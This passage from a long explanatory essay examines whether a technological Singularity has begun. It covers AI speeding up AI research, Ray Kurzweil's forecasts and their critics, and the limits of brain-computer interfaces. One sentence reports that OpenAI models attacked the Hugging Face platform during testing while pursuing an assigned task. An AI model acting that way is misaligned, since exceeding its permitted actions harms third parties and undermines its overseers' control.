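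DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic, telling the *Financial Times* on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, explains that AI now helps researchers design models, generate training data and find errors, but that Kavukcuoglu did not say the loop runs on its own. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, but these were variants that balanced speed and depth differently, so the releases do not show that the time between generations had fallen to a week or two.

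The two statements can both be true. Research may need ever more effort to keep progress steady, as Bloom and colleagues found with computer chips. AI could be supplying much of that extra effort at DeepMind without making the index rise any faster. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking two months after the September figures, and may have seen a change too recent to appear in them.

The best outside evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR's staff spent eleven weeks interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included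 models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. That would mean progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and AI raised this to 1.9. Clark told his audience in Bangkok that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. If both figures are right, the increase in code has brought a much smaller increase in the speed of progress, as one would expect if much of the work isn't writing code.

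Few outsiders can check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) drew attention to this and to the report's publication two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the work but accepted free use of the company's models.

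Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when progress is about twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stressed that METR had seen no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

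The main uncertainty is whether the acceleration compounds, because a rise over one year could be the start of an explosion or a one-off increase in speed. Some bottlenecks, such as training time, might begin to matter only once everything else is much faster.

### The paper that found no explosion

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, published at the end of November 2025, El Louadi (2025) argued that nobody had observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good's paper. Some of his evidence is now out of date. The newest model he considered was OpenAI's o3, and he found no sign that AI was speeding up its own development. METR later estimated that the pace at Anthropic had changed in October 2025, shortly before his paper appeared, although it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed at first.

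His evidence from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was also weak from the start. He noted that yearly gains on the test fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100 percent, so gains had to shrink as the best models approached full marks, even if the models were improving faster than ever.

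His central claim, that no AI system had ever shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without human direction, has held up better. There is no such system in DeepMind's or METR's figures. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computers. El Louadi was therefore right that there had been no intelligence explosion, but his paper is out of date on how much AI contributes to AI research.

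### Who sets the goals, and who can see ahead

In July, OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, and some people took this as a sign that the Singularity had arrived. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group disagreed. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a real Singularity, AI would set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The OpenAI models were trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

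Jackson's objection is strong against anyone who says that people have already lost control of AI. It is weaker against Clark or Stripe, because research and business can speed up enormously while people still choose the goals. An intelligence explosion could also begin that way, if people kept instructing each generation of AI to build a better one.

Whether the Singularity has begun in the event-horizon sense depends on whether anyone can still see what is coming. Marcus thinks people can. Stripe is less confident, writing in its letter that many predictions by wise people "have already been abjectly falsified". Altman's 2025 essay is a useful test because he made predictions in it while claiming to be past the event horizon. He predicted that 2026 would probably bring AI systems capable of novel insights, and the year's mathematics proved him right. He did not say which problems they would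 solve, just as a spectator could expect Deep Blue to win without knowing its next move. He also predicted that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world.

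## Kurzweil's forecast of a merger with machines by 2045

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who now works at Google, did more than any other writer to connect the Singularity with human enhancement in the public mind. He developed machines that read text, recognise speech and imitate musical instruments. In 1999 he forecast human-level AI by 2029, and in 2005 he forecast that people would merge with AI in a Singularity around 2045. He still gives both dates. The 2029 date now looks reasonable, but his dates for changing human bodies and brains have a much worse record, and computing has fallen far behind the trend he used to calculate 2045.

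### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technology continues biological evolution, and that evolution speeds up because each stage provides better tools for the next. The first cells took billions of years to appear, our own species took hundreds of thousands, and by 2000 a major new technology took only a few years. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

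He seems to have reached this figure by applying the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade, since 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. A rate that rises smoothly gives about 15,000 years. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess objected to a related claim, that the world would make another twenty years' worth of progress in fourteen years and the same again in seven. Bess supposed that the intervals go on halving and called the result absurd. If they did, progress would become infinite in 2028, because 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … = 28. With a rate that doubles every decade, progress would stay finite at any date, because the intervals would be about 13, 7, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and their total would grow without limit. A more serious problem is that nobody can check any of these figures, because there is no unit for a year of progress.

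Kurzweil measured progress in computing by plotting how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, on 49 machines, starting with the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census. The number of calculations doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000.

He explained the pattern with a simple model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. More knowledge gives better computers, and better computers help people to add knowledge, so W grows in proportion to its size:

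dW/dt = aW

This is ordinary exponential growth. But a successful industry also attracts more money. If spending on computing grows exponentially too, the growth rate itself keeps rising:

dW/dt = a × e^(bt) × W

The result is double-exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. Kurzweil knew that a slightly different equation, dW/dt = W², would produce a mathematical singularity. He preferred the double exponential because it matched his data and he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy.

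The model does not account for ideas becoming harder to find. If Charles Jones is right that they do, the extra money Kurzweil counts on to accelerate progress may only keep it from slowing.

### How he arrived at 2045

Kurzweil estimated that a computer would need about 10^16 calculations per second to do what a human brain does. Ten billion people would then have a combined capacity of 10^26. To find out when $1,000 would buy as much, he fitted a formula to the machines of the twentieth century:

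calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2023, the whole exponent comes to 16, so $1,000 should have bought the equivalent of one brain. For 2049, it comes to 26, enough for every brain on Earth. The world was already spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times $1,000. At that level of spending, the computers built in a single year would have a billion times the capacity of all humanity. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) identifies this as the basis of Kurzweil's 2045 date and notes that he never explained why the threshold should be a billion instead of a million or a trillion.

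In his sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when the earlier book came out, a figure that makes it possible to check the formula.

| | 2005 formula | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per dollar, 2005 to 2023 | 220,000-fold | 11,200-fold |
| Average doubling time | 12 months | 16 months |
| Calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023 | 10^16 | about 10^14 |
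| Year when $1,000 buys 10^26 | 2049 | 2070s, at the same pace |

An 11,200-fold rise in eighteen years is very large, but it is only a twentieth of what the formula predicted. The total shortfall in 2023 was larger, about a hundredfold according to *Halfway to the Singularity*, presumably because the formula was already too high in 2005. Kurzweil has since cited a newer Nvidia chip that does half a trillion calculations per second per dollar. At that rate, $1,000 would buy 5 × 10^14 calculations per second, a twentieth of a brain's capacity.

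These figures depend on which machines one counts, and Kurzweil's chart shows only the best value available at each date. Other analysts find that price-performance doubles every two to three years. At two and a half years per doubling, the rise since 2005 would be only about 150-fold. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* defends Kurzweil by adding a 2023 graphics card to his original chart and shows that the card continues the trend since 1900.

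Even at the sequel's faster pace, Kurzweil's threshold moves from the 2040s to the 2070s. Spending ten times as much on computers would bring it forward by only four or five years. Kurzweil still wrote in 2024 that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". He could reply that the Singularity is defined by what computers make possible rather than by a number of calculations, but he would then need another reason for choosing 2045.

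### From nanobots to neurons in the cloud

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the Singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He predicted that computers would pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s. Engineers would also build nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell or smaller, and billions of them would enter the brain's capillaries. They would exchange signals with neurons, create virtual reality from inside the nervous system and add to the brain's intelligence. The artificial part of each mind would at least double in power every year while the biological part stayed the same, so people would eventually do most of their thinking outside their neurons.

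By 2024, Kurzweil had come to define the Singularity as the merger itself, the event in which people add layers of "virtual neurons in the cloud" to their brains. The extra thinking would happen in distant computers, and the hardware in the head would mainly provide the connection. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, this connection would need a few million to a few tens of millions of channels.

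The New Republic's *The Prophet* quotes Kurzweil's claim that "We will extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045". The millionfold growth would be in the computing power available to each person. Thorstad's comparison of chips with chess programs suggests that intelligence might grow far less.

In a January 2026 interview summarised in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, Kurzweil gave a nearer target, saying that the next ten years would bring "my definition of singularity", in which everyone is at least a thousand times more intelligent. This fits his older forecast if the artificial part of intelligence doubles every year, because ten doublings give a thousandfold rise and twenty give a millionfold one. But it also lowers the standard for the Singularity, and would let him announce it in 2036. He expects people to be unable to tell whether an idea came from their brain or from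 the computer.

Kurzweil now advises Subsense, a company developing brain-computer interfaces. In November he told Fortune that people created AI and that merging with it is "a way of us expanding who we are" (*Will AI ever attain consciousness?*, 2026). In the same article, the philosopher Susan Schneider warned that someone who undergoes many such changes may end up a different person.

### How often he has been right

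Kurzweil's admirers often say that 86 percent of his predictions have come true, a figure from his own 2010 review of 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", including some that came true a year or two late. TeamDay presents the figure as his accuracy over thirty years, but it covers only the predictions for 2009.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organised two outside reviews on the forum LessWrong, in which volunteers graded predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports the results.

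| Predictions made in 1999 | Number | True | False | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| For 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% | 9% |

The volunteers had no stake in the score, so their assessment is the better measure, although many of the grades still required judgement. A score of 42 percent after ten years is good for predictions as specific as Kurzweil's. For example, he predicted that people would buy most books, music and software without receiving a physical object. His predictions for twenty years ahead scored much worse. The second review also found that many of the predictions for 2009 that had failed by 2012 had come true by 2020, so his typical mistake was to predict developments too early.

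### The AI dates

This habit makes his 2029 forecast for AI more impressive. Eleven years after Kurzweil made it, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI before 2040. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, though they still fail at more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. In the January interview, Kurzweil rejected Elon Musk's date of 2026 and said that everyone would accept that AGI had arrived by 2029. His definition of AGI requires expertise in thousands of fields.

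In 2002 Kurzweil also made a formal bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges talking to it by text would be unable to tell it from a person. Under their rules, three judges question the computer and three people for two hours each. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of their tests, but those conversations lasted five minutes.

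Kurzweil was less accurate about how AI would advance. In his 2001 essay, he called scanning the brain and copying its design the "most compelling scenario." He also mentioned training large neural networks and having computers read the world's literature, which is much closer to what happened. His hardware forecasts had mixed results. He expected a supercomputer to match the brain by 2010, and Japan's K computer reached 10^16 calculations per second in 2011. He expected personal computers to match it by about 2020, but they did not. AI has still stayed roughly on his schedule, partly because companies made up for the higher price of computing by buying enormous amounts of it.

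### The dates for bodies and brains

Buying more computers does not help medicine in the same way. At a 2003 conference, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years a drug would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that it would take five to ten years, because researchers had already achieved the effect in mice by blocking one gene. Effective weight-loss drugs took nearly twenty years to arrive, however, and they work mainly by reducing appetite.

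He has been even less successful in predicting the end of ageing. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, cites his 2009 claim that technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024, the year he turned 76. He now predicts "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year to a person's remaining life for every year that passes. In 2024 he said that diligent people would reach it by 2029, but in January 2026 he changed the date to 2032. In June, Hopewell (2026), in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*, reported a looser version of the prediction, that ageing could stop being a one-way process within about a decade.

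Kurzweil told Jefferson Public Radio (2025) that he does not guarantee immortality and means only that "we can keep going without getting older". Death rates could show whether this was happening. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years, so medicine would have to cut the death rate at every age by about 8 percent a year to keep that risk level. In rich countries, death rates have usually fallen by closer to 1 or 2 percent a year.

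The nanobots do not exist either. In 2005 Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to produce almost any physical object from cheap raw materials during the 2020s, and no machine comes close to doing this. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that the brain has too little free space for nanobots to move. Putting the extra neurons in the cloud would keep most of the hardware out of the head, but someone would still have to build the connection to the brain. The merger date therefore deserves much less confidence than the AI date, even though Kurzweil presents them as parts of one forecast.

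### Do the curves level off?

The physicist Theodore Modis argues that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential forever. Real growth usually follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens as it approaches a limit. Kurzweil often points to the "knee" of the curve, where growth becomes noticeable and then explosive. Modis calculates that if the curve is really an S, a quantity that has reached the knee will grow by only a factor of about 100.

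Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new one takes over when the old one reaches its limit. Computing has already moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to come next. Engineers now stack some components, but nearly all chips are still silicon. Growth continued, as he predicted, but with a doubling time of 16 months instead of 12 or less.

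Independent data support part of his history. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* found that storage, bandwidth and computing speed all improved faster than exponentially over long periods, but it could not determine whether the growth followed a curve that reaches infinity. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated that the world's total computing capacity grew 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that. Some of this growth came from people buying more machines, and the estimates stop in 2007.

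In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computers improved only about tenfold in the century before the Second World War, then by an average of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001, doubling about every 19 months. Kurzweil's figures, by contrast, imply a thousandfold rise between 1910 and 1940 alone. If Nordhaus is right, much of the apparent acceleration was a single jump in the growth rate when electronic computers arrived, and there is less reason to expect the rate to keep rising.

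### Who chose the milestones?

For the longer history, Kurzweil plotted the gap between important events against how long ago they happened. The points, from the origin of life to the Web, lie close to a straight line. Critics suspect that he chose events that fit the trend. He answered by combining fifteen lists from other sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. Modis himself had condensed such lists into 28 milestones.

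But people who compile lists independently can still share a bias towards recent events, and Kurzweil's examples suggest they did. He puts two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web. Life began nearly 4 billion years ago, and the personal computer was about 28 years old when the book appeared in 2005, so each gap is about half the time from the first event to the book's publication. If every gap followed this rule, the gaps would shrink to zero in 2005, but no Singularity occurred that year. Someone drawing the chart in 1900, when the telephone and electric light were recent, might have found a climax in 1900.

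*Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* similarly complains that he ignores many technologies that broke his law. Passenger aircraft are hardly faster than they were seventy years ago. Kurzweil can reply that his law applies most precisely to information technology, and that biology is becoming a branch of it. The cost of reading a human genome has indeed fallen by about 99.997 percent since 2005. Yet new drugs became far more expensive to develop over the decades when computing became cheaper, so inexpensive biological data have not yet led to cheap cures.

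### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, gave a reason for this in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article he wrote with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. As scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they discover more special cases and need more specialised theories to explain them. Allen called this the "complexity brake" and expected it to slow progress in understanding the brain and in writing software as intelligent as a person.

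Kurzweil answered that the brain cannot be as complicated as it looks, because its design has to fit in the genome. He calculated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, about half of which describe the brain. He concluded that the brain must repeat the same basic patterns many times. This is a fair point about the instructions for growing a brain, but an adult brain also contains what its owner has learned, and a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand.

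AI developers have since avoided much of Allen's "complexity brake", because they can train a capable system without understanding the brain or the details of how the system itself works. Enhancing a particular brain, however, requires knowing what its signals mean and how to add to them safely, so Allen's objection is still strong against the merger.

### Looking for the Singularity in the economy

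Nordhaus returned to the subject in 2015 with *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He reasoned that rapid progress in computing can speed up the whole economy only if people can easily substitute information for other things. If they cannot, computing becomes very cheap, its share of spending falls, and slower industries such as housing and care hold back overall growth. He tested for signs of an approaching Singularity, such as accelerating productivity and a rising share of income going to capital. Most of the tests were negative, and the few positive ones implied that a Singularity was still many decades away.

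The economist John Quiggin had raised the issue in a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. He reprinted the review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) because he considers its discussion of Moore's law and demand the part most relevant to current arguments about AI and growth.

Figures in *Halfway to the Singularity* show why economists were sceptical. American productivity rose by 112 percent between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73 percent between 1985 and 2019, while computers were improving enormously. Kurzweil has long argued that official statistics miss much of the benefit of better and cheaper devices. That may explain some of the slowdown, but the missing benefits would have to be very large for productivity growth to have accelerated. The figures are better evidence against his account of the past than against his forecast, because they end before the current AI systems,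 which can replace many more kinds of work than a personal computer could.

### A religion, or a plan to replace people?

Other critics object to the forecast as a belief system. Kurzweil promises longer life and transformed bodies, and he sets a date for the end of the familiar world, which reminded the philosopher John Gray of apocalyptic myths. Kurzweil divides history into six epochs. The merger is the fifth, and in the sixth intelligence spreads through the cosmos and "the universe wakes up". He calls people who have thought through what the Singularity means for their own lives "singularitarians".

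Kurzweil says he reached these views by studying technology and that they rest on understanding, not faith. A forecast can resemble religion without being false, and he published dates that others could check. The comparison with religion is stronger when a prediction fails to come true by its date. If the predicted end of ageing can always be postponed by a few years, no evidence can count against it.

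In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres trace seven movements back to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that these movements drive the race to build AGI. The acronym stands for the movements, which include transhumanism, singularitarianism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres also argue that the promise of a technological paradise draws attention away from the harm AI does to people now, and that developers should build systems for specific purposes instead of AGI.

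Torres (2026) argues in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* that uploaded people would be a new species because they would have no bodies, would not age and could share memories directly. Torres also doubts that the rich would let everyone else join them. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) cites an October post in which Musk described spreading superintelligence to the stars as a great success for a "biological bootloader", a species whose role is to start up its successor.

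Defenders dispute both the label and the conclusion. James Hughes, a transhumanist sociologist, has compared the TESCREAL theory to a conspiracy theory that ties together groups with very different politics. Some people it covers, such as Yudkowsky, want to stop the development of superhuman AI. Scott Alexander, whom Torres also includes, wants to take time to make such AI safe, but argues that banning it forever would leave humanity in "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Sam Altman wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools to improve people's lives, "not entities to replace them". Torres points out, however, that in 2017 Altman described a merger as the best hope of surviving superintelligence.

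Kurzweil answers that machines descended from human civilisation "will be human, even if they are not biological". This defines "human" to include such machines, and someone who values human bodies and ordinary lifespans has no reason to accept that definition. But Torres's idea of a new species fits uploads better than people with implants, who still have bodies and brains. Torres's argument therefore applies to Kurzweil's merger mainly in its later stages, when the artificial part of the mind does most of the thinking.

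Torres claims that practically none of the world's 8.3 billion people want digital beings to take over, but cites no survey. The question of consent arises whatever the number, because Kurzweil expects some people to remain unenhanced. He thinks superhuman minds would serve these people devotedly, using only "a trivial portion" of their own intellectual power. Those who declined the merger would depend on the continued goodwill of minds they could not understand or control.

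## Brain-computer interfaces as a way to keep pace with machines

Kurzweil presents the merger he expects by 2045 as an expansion of human life, while Elon Musk and Sam Altman argue for it more as self-defence. Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016. A year later, he warned that people would have to connect their brains to technology to avoid "being left behind and being effectively useless, or like a pet" (Forlini, 2026, *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*). According to Kahn, Musk and Altman see merging with computers as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines.

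Supporters of brain-computer interfaces argue that people communicate too slowly to keep pace with machines. Computers can exchange billions of bits a second, while a person has to put a request into words and then say or type them. Scientific American reports that Musk calls this the "bandwidth problem". If speaking and typing cause the delay, a device that reads the brain directly would remove it, and people could work with AI as fast as they can think.

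Keeping up with a superintelligence and controlling one are separate aims. Keeping up would require people to contribute something the machine could not do faster alone, while control would require them to understand what it was doing and be able to stop it. A faster link between brain and computer helps with either aim only if people have much more to communicate than their hands and mouths can convey, and most measurements suggest they do not have much more.

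Some supporters expect competition to push people into getting brain implants. The AI entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told the TED conference in 2026 that people would resist implants for a while after a colleague got one, as they did with smartphones, and then give in (described in an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, 2026). His prediction assumes that implants will give healthy people an advantage at work.

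### From electrode to action

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode within about a tenth of a millimetre of a neuron can pick up its individual spikes. An electrode farther away, or inside a blood vessel, records the combined activity of many neurons.

Neuralink's N1 implant is about the size of a US quarter and sits in the skull. Its electrodes are carried on 64 threads, each thinner than a human hair. Vance describes in *The Merge* how the company's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of bone, and a robot sewed the threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Arbaugh had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016 and had used a stick in his mouth to tap a screen. With the implant, he could move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

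The decoder is the software that turns spikes into commands. To train one, the patient typically watches a cursor move and imagines making the same movement. One neuron may fire faster when he intends to move right, and another when he intends to move up. The software counts each neuron's spikes over a few hundredths of a second and finds the weights that best predict the intended movement. In a simple decoder, the cursor's sideways speed is a weighted sum:

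sideways speed = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first neuron's firing rate and w₁ is its weight, which is positive if the neuron fires more for movement to the right and negative if it fires more for movement to the left. A second sum gives the vertical speed. The patient sees the result and corrects it, as people do with a mouse. Because the signals drift, the decoder needs regular adjustment.

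Speech decoders use signals from the brain areas that control the lips, tongue, jaw and voice box. The software estimates many times a second which sound the patient is trying to make. A language model then picks the most likely words, and a synthesiser can read them aloud. Both kinds of decoder depend mainly on attempts to move, which are a small part of mental activity.

### Neuralink, Synchron and Paradromics

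Neuralink's main rivals include Synchron, whose implant avoids opening the skull, and Paradromics, which concentrates on restoring speech.

| | Neuralink N1 | Synchron Stentrode | Paradromics Connexus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | 1,024 | 16 | 421 |
| Where they sit | in the motor cortex | in a blood vessel beside it | in the cortex |
| Surgery | through the skull, by robot | through a vein in the neck | through the skull |
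| People implanted | more than 30 | 15 | at least 1 |
| US stage, late 2026 | pivotal trial approved | enrolment paused | early feasibility study |

An early feasibility study tests a device in a few people. A pivotal trial is the larger study that a company needs before it asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell the device. Deep-brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease have been on sale for decades, but the FDA has not yet approved a long-term implant that lets people control a computer.

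Forlini's description of Neuralink and Synchron as "neck and neck" in the FDA process was already doubtful when the article appeared on 21 November. Nine days earlier, WIRED had reported that Synchron had stopped enrolling patients for its second-generation device because of a problem with the lead, the wire that connects the electrodes to electronics elsewhere in the body. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) adds that no safety hazard had been found and that the FDA had not asked for the pause. In June, Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) had reported that Synchron was preparing to start its pivotal trial before the end of the year.

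On 25 November, Neuralink announced that it too had FDA approval for a pivotal trial. Patients with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has approved the trial, not the implant, and that the company did not say how many people would take part or for how long.

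Synchron still has the longest record with a device of its kind. Ten people received the first generation of the Stentrode, and one has used it for more than five years, according to Huxiu. The device's signals stayed stable over twelve months. But because its electrodes sit inside a blood vessel, they pick up much less detail than electrodes next to neurons, and better software can only partly make up for that.

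### Merge Labs and Subsense

Altman and Kurzweil are both involved with companies that want to avoid putting electrodes in the brain. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which raised $250 million at an $850 million valuation in January 2026, with backing from OpenAI, according to glia.ca's *Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The company wants to communicate with neurons using ultrasound, which is sound too high-pitched to hear that can travel deep into tissue.

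Merge Labs does not appear to have published any results in people. Ultrasound has a short record of use on human brains. In a 2025 experiment that glia.ca lists, another group aimed it at the part of the brain that handles smell and produced artificial sensations of smell. Reading the brain quickly is harder, because ordinary ultrasound imaging detects changes in blood flow, which lag behind the activity of neurons by a second or more. To build an interface faster than typing, a company would have to find a way around that delay.

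Subsense is at an earlier stage. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes the company's plan to send charged nanoparticles into the brain, inhaled like a nasal spray. A cap containing magnetic coils would then use them to read or stimulate neurons. When Kurzweil joined as an adviser in September 2026, the company had raised $27 million, was experimenting on mice, and had only a non-working mock-up of the cap. These particles are the closest thing to the nanobots Kurzweil predicted in 2005, but no one has shown that they can carry a message to or from a human brain.

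### How fast the best implants are

Neuralink measures cursor control with a game in which one square of a grid lights up and the player has to click on it. The score depends on the number of squares, N:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (right clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, so a choice among about a thousand squares conveys about 10 bits. Neuralink reported in 2024 that Arbaugh scored 4.6 bits per second in his first research session and later 8.0. On a 30-by-30 grid, a score of 8.0 requires about 49 more right clicks than wrong ones each minute. The company's engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse.

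For speech, the best-documented results come from university trials, each with a single patient.

| Trial | Patient and task | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | woman with ALS, 128 electrodes, tried to say sentences from a screen | 62 words a minute | 24% of words |
| University of California, Davis, 2025 | man with ALS, 256 electrodes, talked freely at home | 56 words a minute | under 1% of words in separate tests with set sentences |

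Both trials used a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The low error rate in the second trial was measured on sentences the researchers chose. In the man's own conversations, where only he knew what he had meant, he marked about 92 percent of sentences as mostly correct. The man, Casey Harrell, takes part in the BrainGate research programme and can now talk for twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026).

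Moran (2026), in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, describes such speeds as approaching natural conversation. That is generous, because 56 words a minute is about a third of the pace recommended for a narrator. But the comparison that matters to Harrell is with his own speech before the implant, when he could not hold a conversation at anything like that speed.

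### Thinking at ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements of how quickly people turn information into action. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist transmits about 10 bits a second. Someone speaking at 160 words a minute transmits about 13.

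Tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it give similar figures, so slow fingers cannot be the explanation. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A recent record-holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Reading is faster, at 28 to 45 bits a second. The eyes and other senses collect about a billion bits a second, almost none of which affects what a person does.

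The investment firm Social Capital cites the same two figures as a reason for implants, comparing people to someone with a fibre-optic connection who can reply only through a dial-up modem. But if Zheng and Meister are right, the brain itself is the main limit on how fast people can reply, so an implant would barely increase their speed.

Their evidence does not fully settle the question, because every measurement ends with something a person does. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) accepts that a faster stream of plans or meanings could exist inside the brain and says that experiments must determine how fast it is. But Jiang doubts that it runs thousands of times faster than behaviour, partly because brains evolved to control bodies. Mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies, perhaps because mammals'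 muscles all work at similar speeds.

### What a faster channel would add

The table shows how much faster a person would communicate through an interface that transmitted thoughts instantly and without errors. The first estimate assumes that thought runs at 10 bits a second, and the second assumes that people can compose sentences as fast as the quickest readers take them in. The second assumption is very generous, since composing a sentence is usually harder than reading one.

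| Method now | Bits per second now | Gain if thought runs at 10 | Gain if thought runs at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing at 40 words a minute | 3.3 | 3 times | 13.5 times |
| Harrell's implant, 56 words a minute | 4.7 | 2.1 times | 9.6 times |
| Typing at 120 words a minute | 10 | none | 4.5 times |
| Speaking at 160 words a minute | 13 | none | 3.4 times |

The perfect interface would help a slow typist, but that person could already work four times as fast by dictating, without surgery. For someone who already speaks to a computer, the interface would be at most about three times as fast, and might be no faster.

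Such gains would not be enough to keep pace with AI. A language model that writes 100 tokens a second, at about four letters each, produces roughly 400 bits a second by the same measure. That is 30 times the rate of speech and nine times the highest estimate for thought. Thousands of copies of the model can also run at once. A person supervising it would fall behind too, because even a fast reader could follow only about a ninth of what one copy wrote.

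Better AI can let a person produce more from a few bits of input, without a faster channel to the machine. A short request may now produce a working program thousands of lines long, because the machine fills in everything the request left out. However, this leaves more of the decisions to the machine.

### The reply from the implant makers

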